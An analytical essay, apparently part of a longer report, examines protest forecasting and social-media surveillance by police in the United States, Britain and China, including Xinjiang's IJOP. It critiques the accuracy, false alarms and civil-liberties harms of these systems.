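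*AI for Social Risk Forecasting and Explanation* (Mahony, Vemuru and colleagues, 2026) describes three proof-of-concept models from the World Bank. They predicted changes in conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo with 63 to 76 per cent accuracy and population movements in the Horn of Africa with 70 to 74 per cent accuracy, and estimated crime in a small island state. Protest was not among the three targets. Without the base rates, it is hard to tell whether these results are better than always predicting no change. The bank wants to use the forecasts to act early and decide where to send resources.

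### What armies and police may be using

The evidence about security agencies is much thinner. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Domestic Terrorism’*, reports that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, researched protest prediction for the US Army before it agreed to build a data platform for immigration enforcement. Ahmed also writes that Palantir developed tools to track protesters for the Army. Tracking people and predicting events are different tasks, and research on either does not prove that the Army used the results. Judging the claim would require the contract or the research itself, which would show what Palantir tried to predict, what data it used and how well it succeeded. Until then, we can say only that a newspaper has reported such research.

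Thompson, in *Can Bahrain predict a protest?*, used data from The Markup to report that Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had mapped past protests in Bahrain as a proof of concept. It is unclear who the potential customers were or whether anyone bought anything. Like a map of past burglaries, the protest map would become a forecast only if police used it to decide where to go next.

Other governments are interested too. Thompson mentions a Russian project to detect and prevent protests using news, social media and video surveillance. *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (Blanvillain, October 2026) reported that French police were experimenting with AI to predict crowd movements and prevent riots.

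### One alert, several uses

Protest forecasts have peaceful uses. Roadblocks in Bolivia have tripled some food prices and kept patients and oxygen from reaching hospitals, according to Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti. With two days' warning, a hospital could stock up. Police could reroute traffic, or prepare for the few people who come to a large march intending to fight.

Muthiah and colleagues argue that protests show a government which issues people care about enough to give up a day's work, something elections and polls do badly. If ministers learned of a grievance early and dealt with it, fewer people would need to march. They think this could even help under a dictatorship, because rulers who know what citizens really think may negotiate a transition instead of holding on to power until they fall.

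Critics fear that governments will use forecasts to stop protests without addressing the grievances behind them. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital-rights group, told Thompson that prediction would let Bahrain put more police on the streets, probably leading to a more violent crackdown, and could end peaceful assembly there as people know it. Muthiah and colleagues accept that both democratic and undemocratic governments could abuse a system like theirs. They recommend transparent and accountable government rather than a ban on the science. This is reasonable advice for a country with independent courts, but it offers no protection elsewhere.

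The argument about dictatorships is also weaker than it looks, because a ruler can understand public anger without knowing where and when people will protest. The peaceful uses each need only part of an alert. A hospital needs only the date and place, while a minister considering a concession needs the reason and the group but not the date. Blocking a lawful march is easiest with all four details. An agency that took the defenders' case seriously could therefore give each user only the relevant details, though this would not restrain an agency that wanted to suppress protests itself.

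Police misuse of the alerts would also be hard to detect from the accuracy figures. If officers sealed off a square and nobody gathered, the newspapers might report no protest, and the alert would count as a false alarm. A march that organisers cancelled because the government had met their demands would look the same.

A harsh police response can also make the next forecast come true. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) used machine learning to forecast the next day's protests during the 2024 uprising, and found that the best predictor was recent, visible violence by the state. If police respond to an alert by beating protesters on Monday, the beatings may draw a larger crowd on Tuesday, and the system's forecast will appear accurate even though its own alert helped cause the protest.

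### From a crowd to its members

A forecast about a crowd is very weak evidence about any one person in it. Suppose an alert correctly predicts a violent march of 5,000 people, and 20 of them attack the police. A marcher picked at random would have a 0.4 per cent chance of being an attacker. The alert could justify having ambulances nearby, but not treating any particular marcher as dangerous. Errors about individuals can also last longer, because a wrong prediction about a person can be copied from one file to the next, whereas police who prepare for a crowd that doesn't appear have only closed a road unnecessarily.

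In practice, however, a forecast can quickly lead to people's names. EMBERS kept about three billion messages, and its "audit trail" let an analyst click on an alert and see the posts and articles behind it. This helps analysts check a forecast, but it also shows them who called for the protest. The cascade model used records of who followed or repeated whom. EMBERS also wrote a short summary of each alert, and the one about Caracas listed the "major players", including the opposition leader Leopoldo López. López was already a public figure, but the same software could list a student organising a first march.

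Forecasting does not require any of this. The Bolivian model uses only headlines and road records, and gives one probability for all six roads together. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti say that nobody should use it to criminalise protest, and its design makes that difficult because it does not show which road protesters will block or who they are. The researchers regard the lack of local detail as a limitation and hope to forecast blockades on individual stretches of road. That would make the warnings more useful to lorry drivers, and also to police who wanted to reach the road before the protesters.

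## Social-media monitoring of protest in the United States and Britain

EMBERS collected protesters' posts to forecast crowds. Ordinary police forces collect such posts with commercial software, usually to learn about individual protesters as well as the crowd. Most of this monitoring identifies protesters or records what they write. Some of it forecasts how many people will come to a march, and a few products claim to predict which individuals are dangerous.

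### How the tools work

A vendor can get posts by buying a feed from the platform, using its interface for software developers, or scraping, which means copying pages automatically. A platform can switch off a feed in a day but has much more trouble stopping a scraper.

An officer then filters the posts down to a number that people can read, either by entering words, hashtags or account names, or by drawing a shape on a map to get the posts sent from inside it. The map is of limited use. British police told Dencik, Hintz and colleagues at Cardiff University that fewer than 2 per cent of tweets carried a location (*Managing 'Threats'*, 2015).

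The software can also summarise the remaining posts. Sentiment analysis estimates the mood of a crowd, in its simplest form by counting positive and negative words. Influence measures count followers and reposts. A network map shows accounts as dots and reposts or mentions as lines, so that the accounts most often reposted or mentioned stand out as hubs. Companies developed many of these measures to find out what customers thought of their products. Mistakes are more serious in policing than in marketing, because a force that misjudges someone's influence may open a file on them.

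The officer then receives an alert or a risk label. An alert points to posts that match a rule, and the officer can open these posts to see whether they matter. A risk label is a claim about a person, which is much harder to check.

### Geofeedia and its "overt threats"

In the summer of 2016 the ACLU of California asked 63 police departments, sheriffs and district attorneys for their records on social-media surveillance software. According to the ACLU's *Police Use of Social Media Surveillance Software Is Escalating*, 20 agencies, 40 per cent of those that had replied, had acquired such software. At least 13 had used or acquired Geofeedia, a tool for searching posts by location. No agency produced a policy limiting how officers could use the software, and the ACLU found no evidence of a public debate or a vote before any purchase.

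Geofeedia's marketing material called unions and activist groups "overt threats". A company representative suggested that police in San Jose use the product to watch the "Ferguson situation", the protests over a police killing in Missouri, about 2,000 miles away. A few days after acquiring the software, San Jose police used it to monitor South Asian, Muslim and Sikh protesters. Police in Fresno had a rival product, MediaSonar, which was promoted as able to find "threats to public safety" by tracking hashtags such as #BlackLivesMatter and #ImUnarmed. Police could use those hashtags to find people who were angry about police shootings, but could hardly tell from them who was dangerous.

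Marketing shows what a company thought police wanted, but it doesn't show what most officers did. Police also had reasons to want such tools, since finding out where a crowd is breaking into shops is ordinary police work. Another promotional email invited the Los Angeles district attorney to learn how Baltimore police had used Geofeedia to "stay one step ahead of the rioters" after the death of Freddie Gray in 2015, which was followed by serious rioting in the city.

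The Baltimore police went further, using face recognition to find and arrest protesters with outstanding warrants, according to *Protest Under a Surveillance State Microscope*, an analysis by POGO, a group that investigates abuses of government power. According to the analysis, they did this even if the warrants had nothing to do with protest. The police used the technology to identify people rather than to predict crime. Going to a protest exposed people to a check they would have avoided by staying at home.

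Geofeedia depended on the platforms for its data. After the ACLU told the companies what it had found, Facebook and Instagram cut off Geofeedia's access in September 2016, and Twitter followed in October. The platforms acted faster than any legislature, but only because the ACLU had obtained the emails. Other vendors were still selling to police.

### Dataminr and Voyager Labs

Dataminr, a New York company with access to Twitter's full stream of public posts, sells alerts about breaking events. In July 2020 The Intercept reported that Dataminr had been sending alerts to police about the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, including where people were gathering. Twitter's rules prohibited the use of its data for surveillance. Dataminr defended the alerts as a public benefit that helped news organisations and emergency services.

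An alert that a crowd has gathered on a bridge reports something already happening, and it can help ambulance crews as well as riot police. Monitoring becomes event forecasting when it picks up a post announcing tomorrow's march. Whether such a service amounts to surveillance of individuals depends largely on whether police receive the accounts along with the location, and on what they keep. POGO reports that the intelligence office of the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) drew criticism for sending unverified "intelligence" from social media to state and local officials, and that it also monitored journalists.

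Voyager Labs offered person-based prediction, claiming that it could infer from people's posts and online contacts whether they had ties to extremism or sympathy for it. Los Angeles police tried its software in 2019, and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, later obtained records of the company's pitch. In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook, sued Voyager, accusing it of using tens of thousands of fake accounts to scrape users' data.

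Contacts can be informative, as Chicago's police assumed when they used arrest records to look for people at risk of gun violence. But a contact reveals little about one person, as an invented example shows. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 who will commit extremist violence, and police already know 20 of them. Each of the 20 has 400 online contacts, none of them shared, which makes 8,000 people. Suppose these contacts include 40 of the 80 violent people whom police do not know about, or 1 contact in 200.

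Flagging every contact would then find half of the unknown attackers. The likelihood ratio would be about 63, compared with 4.3 for COMPAS. But only 40 of the 8,000 people flagged, or one in 200, would be attackers. The other 7,960 would include cousins, former classmates, journalists and perhaps someone who had argued with the extremist for years. Software could do better by also analysing what people wrote, but a vendor that claims its software does so should be able to state how many harmless people the software flags.

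### What British police tried to predict

British police began using social media regularly to monitor protest in about 2012, after riots the previous summer had caught them unprepared. In August and September 2015, Dencik and colleagues interviewed five senior officers for about 90 minutes each. They also collected tweets about three London protests and analysed them much as the officers had described. The sample was too small to represent the police as a whole, and the researchers could not check the officers' accounts, but the five included the head of open-source and social-media work at the national counter-terrorism command and a former head of the national domestic extremism unit.

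The officers mainly wanted to forecast how many people would come to a demonstration, who they would be and whether any of them planned violence or disruption. Facebook event pages gave a rough idea of numbers. To find signs of trouble, officers drew up a new list of "threat words" for each event and tried to allow for double meanings, such as "flares", which can mean pyrotechnics or trousers. They paid particular attention to groups they believed had been violent before.

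The police officers did not rely heavily on software to monitor social media. One called sentiment analysis "over-rated", and another said, "all our tools can do nothing more than Google." Police had bought the programs ready-made or had them supplied under contract, and did not necessarily know how the algorithms worked. They tested a tool by running it on a real event and comparing the results with informants' reports and existing databases. One officer said that algorithms "only shape our thoughts rather than make the decision".

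For the 2012 London Olympics, police collected 31 million tweets containing relevant keywords. Automatic filters reduced these to 15,000, about one in 2,000, which officers assessed to produce 2,500 intelligence reports. Nobody has published how many of the reports described a real threat or how many threats the filters discarded, so these figures can't be used to calculate the positive predictive value or the sensitivity.

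People who review software's results can catch its mistakes, but they can also bring back the assumptions that the software was supposed to remove. Dencik and colleagues mention earlier research in which police officers rated the tension in tweets and agreed with one another unusually often. Their agreement could mean that they were expert at recognising tension, or only that they shared a view of what it looked like.

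A forecast could lead police to visit people before a protest. One officer explained that police might arrest someone at home if that person had written about taking illegal flares to a march. If the person only talked about causing "mayhem", officers might visit and suggest a different plan. Officers had also visited organisers they did not suspect of anything, to ask how police could help the protest go safely.

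### Threat words at three marches

The researchers' analysis suggests the officers were right to be cautious about the software. For an anti-austerity march on June 20, 2015, they collected 322,005 tweets over eight days and analysed a sample of 53,688. Only 70 of these had location data. Three quarters of the tweets came from the day of the march and just 5 per cent from the days before, so there was little data for forecasting.

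The threat words were no more reliable, because counting them cannot distinguish a threat from a complaint about the police. In the sample, "violence" appeared 69 times and "violent" in 19 tweets. The hashtag #blackbloc, named after a tactic in which masked protesters dress in black and sometimes damage property, appeared 44 times. But #greenbloc appeared 202 times and #housingbloc 43 times, because environmentalists and housing campaigners also used "bloc" for their own sections of the march.

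A protest against an arms fair that September presented a different problem, because "weapons", "guns" and "bomb" were ordinary words for discussing its subject. A filter that included these words would flag many harmless tweets, but one without them could miss an actual bomb threat.

Network maps had mixed results in identifying protest organisers. One of the most prominent accounts in the anti-austerity tweets belonged to someone with 35,800 followers who posted about all sorts of news and probably had no part in organising the march. The map worked better for the arms-fair protest, where the two largest hubs were the accounts of groups openly campaigning against the fair, but police could have identified those organisers from public material such as leaflets.

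Dencik and colleagues had only tweets and one analysis program, while police had several programs and their own intelligence, so police may well have done better. Police could also have learned more from early tweets than one would expect from the 5 per cent figure, since one detailed announcement can be more useful than thousands of comments.

### The Philadelphia bulletin

Fusion centres are American offices in which local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. They multiplied after the attacks of September 11, 2001, before which agencies had failed to share what they knew about the hijackers. Critics have long accused them of doing little to stop terrorism while casting suspicion on lawful protesters.

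The Philadelphia police department houses one of these offices, the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center. In December 2025 its analysts wrote a bulletin about opposition to new artificial intelligence data centres. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) made the bulletin public the following June. The analysts judged that "domestic violent extremists", an official term that covers groups from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested in targeting" data centres in the region. They listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of the risk, even though the First Amendment protects speech, assembly and petitions to the government.

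The analysts had "medium confidence" in the threat but admitted to "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centres in the area. The section on data centres took up about three of the bulletin's 13 pages and cited news articles, a journal article and DHS reports drawn from public material, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026).

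Some of the posts they cited were alarming. Users of an anti-capitalist blog and other sites had written of wanting to "burn down" data centres or to visit them carrying explosives. Other posts were not alarming, and Sledge and Biddle found among them a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the science-fiction novel *Dune*.

A police spokesman, Sergeant Eric Gripp, declined to discuss the bulletin but said that assessments of this kind provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful activity as criminal. Paul Hetznecker, a civil-rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the bulletin an effort to "demonize community opposition". Pennsylvania had a similar dispute in 2010, when the governor, Ed Rendell, apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

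WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* (2026) drew on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from DHS, the FBI and fusion centres, and described a national shift towards monitoring a new and very broad category of people. In one of the reports, quoted by Tom's Hardware, a New York intelligence bureau warned that AI over the next five years "may fuel large-scale protests" that turn into unrest and extremist violence, a forecast so hedged and long-range that it is hard to disprove.

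### What happened after the bulletin

Unlike an EMBERS alert, the Philadelphia forecast had no date, so events can test it only loosely.

Its safest prediction, that local projects would meet "significant pushback", matched a national trend. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), by The Soufan Center, a research group on security and terrorism, reports that by July 2026 New York had imposed a statewide moratorium on the largest data centres and a Gallup poll had found that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre built locally.

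The broader warning about violence also proved right, though not in Philadelphia. On April 6, 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Police called the shooting isolated, according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026). Four days later a man threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In June the authorities charged five people with conspiracy to murder over a plot against a martial-arts event at the White House. The group's grievances included data centres, the Miami Herald reported.

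Later that month an explosion damaged an electrical substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a data centre. Prosecutors allege that a 23-year-old man was trying to place a homemade bomb there (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*). The trial is due in March 2027. Rossmann gives no motive, so it is too early to count the explosion as an attack on data centres.

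The analysts therefore deserve some credit for taking the danger seriously, but they could have anticipated it without searching local activists' posts. A month earlier, The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) had warned that online threats to sabotage data centres were multiplying. Anarchists had also set fire to a data-centre building site in France that November, as Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026) recounts. None of the attacks described in either work took place in the Philadelphia region, but this is only weak evidence against the local forecast, because attacks are rare and the analysts set no deadline.

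### Is protest a sign of violence?

The analysts' use of opposition to data centres as an indicator is harder to defend than their general warning. If every future attacker opposes data centres, and so do 70 per cent of everyone else, opposition has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.7, or about 1.4, which gives police almost no help in identifying attackers. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, makes the same point about Indianapolis, where many constituents spoke out against the project and one person turned to violence.

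Disruptive protest is rarer than opposition, so it could be a better indicator of who will carry out an attack. To find out, police would need to know how many attackers had disrupted meetings or blocked roads beforehand, and how many peaceful opponents had done the same. That would be difficult because, as Lubrano notes, nobody has a comprehensive database even of the attacks.

Police also help to decide what counts as disruptive. *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026) reports that by early August police had arrested at least 37 people that year for protesting against data centres, and that most had acted peacefully and broken only "petty rules". If an officer arrests a resident for breaking a minor rule at a council meeting, the next analyst can count the arrest as disruptive activity and conclude that the risk is rising. A similar feedback loop raised Helen's score.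 But some of the trouble came from others. In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported threats against local officials as well as arrests at meetings.

The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends looking for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action, rather than for opposition alone. The Soufan Center collected posts about data centres for a year and found hundreds with threatening language, a small fraction of all the opposition. The posts that seemed more rhetorical than credible tended to combine a word like "fire" or "arson" with a general target, such as "a data center". The wish to "burn down" data centres that the Philadelphia analysts quoted follows this pattern. A post about taking explosives to a data centre is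 more worrying and would justify a closer look at its author, but not at everyone who had complained about electricity bills on the same site.

Extremist labels can also spread without the evidence for them. The Philadelphia centre sent its bulletin through the national network of fusion centres, to officers who had no easy way to judge a local blog. In Georgia, between December 2022 and May 2023, the authorities obtained at least 17 arrest warrants with sworn statements that DHS had classified Defend the Atlanta Forest, which opposed a police training centre, as violent extremists. DHS had never done so, according to a letter from the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023). The warrants covered protesters, a legal observer and three people who ran a bail fund.

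### Posts that anyone can read

Police in both countries defend monitoring by pointing out that the posts are public. If a neighbour may read a threat to burn down a building, a detective should be allowed to read it too. People who announce a crime in public can hardly complain that the police noticed, and the public would rightly blame officers who ignored the announcement.

Police in Philadelphia say they have used social media to head off looting, illegal car meetups and even shootings. One British officer suspected that better monitoring would have revealed the tension in London in 2011, when police shot Mark Duggan on a Thursday and riots began that Saturday. These examples are plausible, but as with the EU's passenger-screening successes, there is no count of the failures, and the British officer was speaking with hindsight.

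British officers compared social-media monitoring with undercover policing. After scandals over undercover work, a former head of the domestic extremism unit wanted a more proportionate way to gather information. Reading a group's public page is less intrusive than sending an officer to befriend its members under a false name. However, Dencik and colleagues could not establish whether police had cut back on the older methods. If police monitor social media in addition to undercover work, total surveillance increases.

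The weakness of the argument is that monitoring software does much more than read posts. Suppose a neighbour sees Helen's post about Saturday's rally. The neighbour learns that she supports the campaign and will probably forget the post within a week. A police program can collect two years of her posts and link them to the accounts that reply to her and the photographs she appears in. The resulting file may show which three friends go to every rally with her, who usually drives, and that she stopped going to church when she joined the campaign. Helen made each post public, but she did not publish the file compiled from them. The police, unlike the neighbour, can also put her on a watchlist.

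The US Army's data bank on activists in the 1960s also drew largely on public sources, but people could still lose jobs because of the files.

British police had partly accepted this point by 2015. One officer told Dencik and colleagues that police used to think anything visible online raised no privacy concerns, but had changed their minds: "if we're surveilling you, then we need authority". Police read the law as requiring authorisation to view a profile more than a couple of times or to keep the data for more than a few days. The European Court of Human Rights later also treated the retention of data as a serious matter in the case of John Catt, an elderly British protester.

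The British rule allows an officer to read an alarming post and act on it at once, but requires a reason before the officer starts a file. Under this rule, the Philadelphia analysts could still have read the post about explosives, but they might have had to explain why they needed to keep the meme.

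## China's prediction of political risk

Chinese police need no warrant to collect personal information, according to The New York Times' *An Invisible Cage* (2022), which drew on hundreds of procurement documents. They use the information to track people they already distrust and, increasingly, to predict who else might cause trouble. Tracking is much more common, though vendors and officials tend to talk about prediction.

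### Key persons and the Golden Shield

Chinese police keep blacklists of "key persons". The New York Times found such lists in more than 100 procurement documents. They covered petitioners, "political agitators", suspected terrorists, drug users and people with mental illness, among others. The authorities decide who goes on a list, often without telling the person, and rarely take anyone off. Some documents also required a "red list" of people the software must ignore. In Guangdong province, these were government officials.

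Police track key persons through the Golden Shield, a national network that the government began planning soon after it crushed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) describes classified blueprints for the network's second phase, which the Chinese defence contractor Huadi worked on with IBM in 2009. One stated aim was to "consolidate Communist Party rule", and the databases were to track hundreds of thousands of people online. IBM says it complied with the law, and Cisco disputes a lawsuit by followers of the banned Falun Gong sect over its part in the network.

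In some systems, officers set alerts by using a menu to specify the people, the place and how often something must happen. They can ask for a warning when four people with a history of protest enter the same park. Police in Nanning wanted an alert whenever more than three key persons checked into the same hotel or nearby hotels. These alerts record and identify people but leave the prediction to the officer, who has to guess whether the four people in the park are planning a march or meeting socially.

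Software that police in Tianjin bought in 2022 from Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker, scores individual petitioners on how likely they are to travel to nearby Beijing. Petitioners take complaints about local officials to higher authorities, and local officials want to prevent these trips because they are embarrassing and may expose wrongdoing. The score depends on a person's family and social ties, past trips and circumstances, and officers can add a description of the person's temperament, such as "paranoid" or "short tempered". The procurement document specifies a higher risk level for people who "have low social status or went through a major tragedy".

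A tragedy may well be a good predictor of petitioning, since many people petition because the government mishandled one. But scoring people on tragedies also gives the highest scores to those with the most to complain about. According to the document, the data would later be used to train machine-learning models, so the first version probably relied on simpler rules.

These systems are less unified than the name Golden Shield suggests. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices and related documents from 2004 to 2020, and judged the coordination of the equipment "partial at best" and its efficacy uncertain. Human Rights Watch, in *China: Police 'Big Data' Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent*, describes one attempt to connect the systems, the Police Cloud, which is meant to reveal hidden relationships between people. Such police data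 includes purchased records of people's orders from large online shops.

In *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) argue that Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security but has not unified the bureaucracy that carries it out. They call the newer AI platforms a workaround for this and warn that the platforms may create new vulnerabilities. Local governments are buying more of them, according to a Financial Times analysis of procurement documents described in OODA Loop's *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*.

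### The Yang family's journeys to Beijing

In April 2009 local authorities in Jiangsu province ordered more than 300 families off their land, which developers wanted for lakeside apartments and villas. One family, the Yangs, farmed an acre and a half. They sued, and in June 2015 a judge ruled the seizure illegal. Within weeks police had rounded up hundreds of human rights lawyers, whom they had identified through the Golden Shield, and officials told the Yangs that the judgment was being overturned.

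Yang Guoliang, his wife Xu Dongqing and their younger daughter Yang Li kept complaining. Kang reports in an Associated Press investigation that the government receives their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, text messages and phone calls. More than a dozen cameras surround their house. The family tried to reach Beijing about 20 times in a few years, but masked men often seized them before they left.

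The order of events matters for working out what the police were predicting. The UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026), based on a letter to the Chinese government that went unanswered for 60 days, gives a chronology. On February 13, 2023, Yang Li and her mother filed a petition at the national complaints office in Beijing. Two days later, police from their home district took them back to Jiangsu. Yang Li's elder sister, Yang Caiying, who lives in Japan, writes in *Stop U.S. & Japanese Tech Giants from Enabling China's Digital Repression* that the surveillance system had flagged them because of the petition. The district's party secretary reportedly warned only later, in September, that the whole family would go on a "key individuals" list to keep them from travelling to Beijing.

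By then nobody needed software to predict that the Yangs would try again. Someone who has set out for Beijing many times will probably do so again, so the base rate is high and most flags will be correct, whereas nearly every flag for violence is wrong. The objection here is that the police were trying to prevent a visit to a government office that exists to receive complaints.

Police monitoring in China sometimes extended to hospital visits. Yang Li was released around the turn of 2026 after a 15-month sentence for "disrupting the work order of state organs". She had late-stage kidney disease and dialysis appointments in Beijing, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Alert* (2026). When police seized her phone in early January, they reportedly refused to return it until they had written down her appointments.

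On January 12, officers in Beijing stopped Yang Li and her father on the way to a place where she hoped to appeal to Xi Jinping in person, a few hours before an appointment. Police intercepted them again on January 18 at their local station, and on January 24 at another station where they had just bought tickets. A forecast that Yang would travel would have been correct each time, but it could not have shown whether she was going to protest or to see a doctor, and the police responded to both in the same way. Chinese Human Rights Defenders report that in August 2025 police seized another activist, Yin Xu'an, in Beijing as he was getting into an ambulance.

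Trying to avoid surveillance can itself attract the police. Zhang Yuqiao, a petitioner in his seventies, told The New York Times that he paid in cash, bought train tickets to the wrong destinations and switched off his phone. He said that whenever he switched it off, officers came to his house to check that he had not left. The Tianjin software has a feature for people with "a certain awareness of anti-reconnaissance". A rule that treats a switched-off phone as a warning will also produce a false alarm whenever the battery dies, but the police need only make a short visit to check.

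### How the Xinjiang platform chose people

Police in Xinjiang, in China's far west, used prediction on a much larger scale and with far worse consequences. Hundreds of people died in riots there in July 2009. The Uyghurs are the region's largely Muslim native people, and officials concluded that police had missed the danger signs because they could not identify which Uyghurs they considered separatists or extremists. The police had plenty of records, but their databases were not connected.

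China eventually adopted the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which ran on software from the Chinese company Landasoft. Landasoft had previously sold i2, an IBM program for police analysis, and copied it for its own product. According to the Associated Press's account of the reporting, the investigation began with Landasoft's internal emails and a database, which the freelance journalist Yael Grauer had obtained. Kang also drew on a leaked copy of the software and interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers.

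Authorities in Xinjiang first set out to combine records from banks, railways, phone companies and other sources, and wanted complete information on suspects' relatives going back three generations. They recruited nearly 100,000 officers to go door to door collecting names, addresses, fingerprints and face scans. Landasoft's software compiled the results into a dossier on each person and attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage", "studied abroad", "overseas phone" or "unemployed".

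In 2017, Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom officials had assigned to gather information on her neighbours, watched a local official use the program. When the official clicked a button marked "Push Alert", the screen filled with names. Sidik said these people would be detained and questioned about suspected ties to terrorism. Administrators questioned the people the software had tagged, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain.

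Chinese authorities sorted people into high, medium and low risk, often using a score out of 100. People lost points for factors such as growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur. In a hypothetical system where people lost ten points for each factor and police detained anyone below 75, a clean-shaven Uyghur man of 30 would score 80 and stay free. A bearded Uyghur man of the same age would score 70 and go to a camp, while a bearded man of that age from another ethnic group would score 80 and stay free.

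Two of the three deductions apply to every young Uyghur, so much of what looks like an individual assessment is a penalty for belonging to a group. These deductions can't help distinguish one young Uyghur from another. They only move all of them closer to detention, so that a fact as trivial as a beard can decide who is detained.

### What happened to false alarms

In one week in 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them ended up in detention. Kang gives no error rate. There may never have been one, because police detained people before they could do what the system had supposedly predicted, so nobody could show that they would have stayed peaceful.

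Even so, for just half of that week's flags to be right, more than 12,000 of the people flagged would have to have been planning violence. If 100 were, which would still be a large number of terrorists, 99.6 per cent of the flags were wrong.

The authorities corrected some technical mistakes. Landasoft's emails show engineers rushing to fix a software bug that had put hundreds of people in the high-risk category, so that those people could be released. A former police officer who checked people's identity cards found that the cameras had often mistaken one person for another. Such mistakes could be proved by checking the code or an identity card, but a person whom the software had correctly identified as having studied abroad had no similar way to prove that they were not a risk.

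Officers also had little reason to look for mistakes. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the Xinjiang government and now lives in Germany, said that officers were told "computers cannot lie" and that the people listed were "absolutely correct" targets. Sidik and five other former officers and administrators described arrest quotas. With a quota, officials can use whatever standard of evidence produces enough arrests, without having to decide how strong the evidence against a person should be.

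Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital, was flagged in February 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss first assumed it was an error and told her, "You're a good person, you shouldn't be listed." Then he found her name in the IJOP and concluded that she would end up in the camps, which she did. Because he knew her personally, his judgment could have been an independent check on a weak prediction, but he deferred to the computer.

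Human reviewers of EU passenger data reject about four in five flags. A reviewer in Xinjiang who rejected as many would have taken a serious risk. In 2018 a young police officer who had sent many people to the camps was himself flagged, and dozens of officials stood by in silence during his arrest. According to Abliz, the authorities would rather "grab thousands of innocents" than miss one criminal.

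### The Xinjiang government's defence

The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity", respects privacy and legal rights, and does not target any ethnic group. It denied large-scale human rights violations. It said Western countries use the same technology, and it called the United States "a true surveillance state".

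Xinjiang faced a real danger of violence. After the 2009 riots, attackers bombed a railway station in Ürümqi, the regional capital, in 2014, hours after Xi Jinping had visited the region. Any government would have wanted to find the people responsible and prevent another attack.

Mass detention would prevent some attacks even if the platform's predictions were worthless, so an absence of attacks would not show that the platform could predict terrorism. Attendance at the compulsory weekly flag-raising in Sidik's housing compound fell from 400 to just over 100 as police arrested residents. If police had chosen those people at random, they would still have caught nearly three quarters of any terrorists who lived there. The government would have to show that the platform identified terrorists more accurately than random selection.

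The claim about ethnicity is simply hard to reconcile with a score that deducted points for being Uyghur.

The comparison with the West is the best part of the defence. A former Xinjiang police official told Kang that "these concepts all came from the West", and American companies did supply much of the equipment. The US Border Patrol also flags drivers for suspicious travel patterns, and the FBI once kept a list of people to detain in an emergency. But no president ever ordered those detentions, and Americans can at least challenge a traffic stop in court. In Qabylqai's case, an officer pushed a confession at her and shouted "Just sign!" In any case, abuses in the United States would be a reason to criticise both governments and would not justify the camps.

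### Geedge and the attempt to use language models

The IJOP mostly applied tags that officials had devised in advance. Researchers at Geedge Networks, which makes a commercial version of China's internet censorship system, hoped that large language models could go further. A large set of the company's internal files leaked online in September 2025. Working at Vanderbilt University, Benson and Goldstein (2026) analysed the files, including minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams, in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*.

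The teams were exploring how language models could combine location histories, social ties and browsing records into profiles of people deemed "harmful". They discussed linking a person's physical movements to their online activity in real time. They wanted to predict what these people might do next, and with whom. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes the intended result as an estimate of someone's "political risk" before they take any public action.

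A language model could plausibly help by reading and summarising messy material in many formats, which used to require large numbers of analysts. Predicting dissent is harder, because a model needs examples of people who later dissented and of similar people who did not. Police records include petitioners and prisoners, but when someone stayed at home after a police visit, it is unclear whether they would have dissented without it.

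Geedge also ran short of computing power. Large models need advanced chips called GPUs, and the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold China slower versions, including the A800, until Washington restricted those too a year later. In the 2024 files, the most recent in the leak, the researchers discuss "GPU limitations". After that they move towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores facts as links, for example between a person, a phone and an address. A knowledge graph can show that two petitioners share a phone number, but it does not by itself forecast what either will do. The team also looked for ways to get more out of its A800s by adapting an existing model in two stages.

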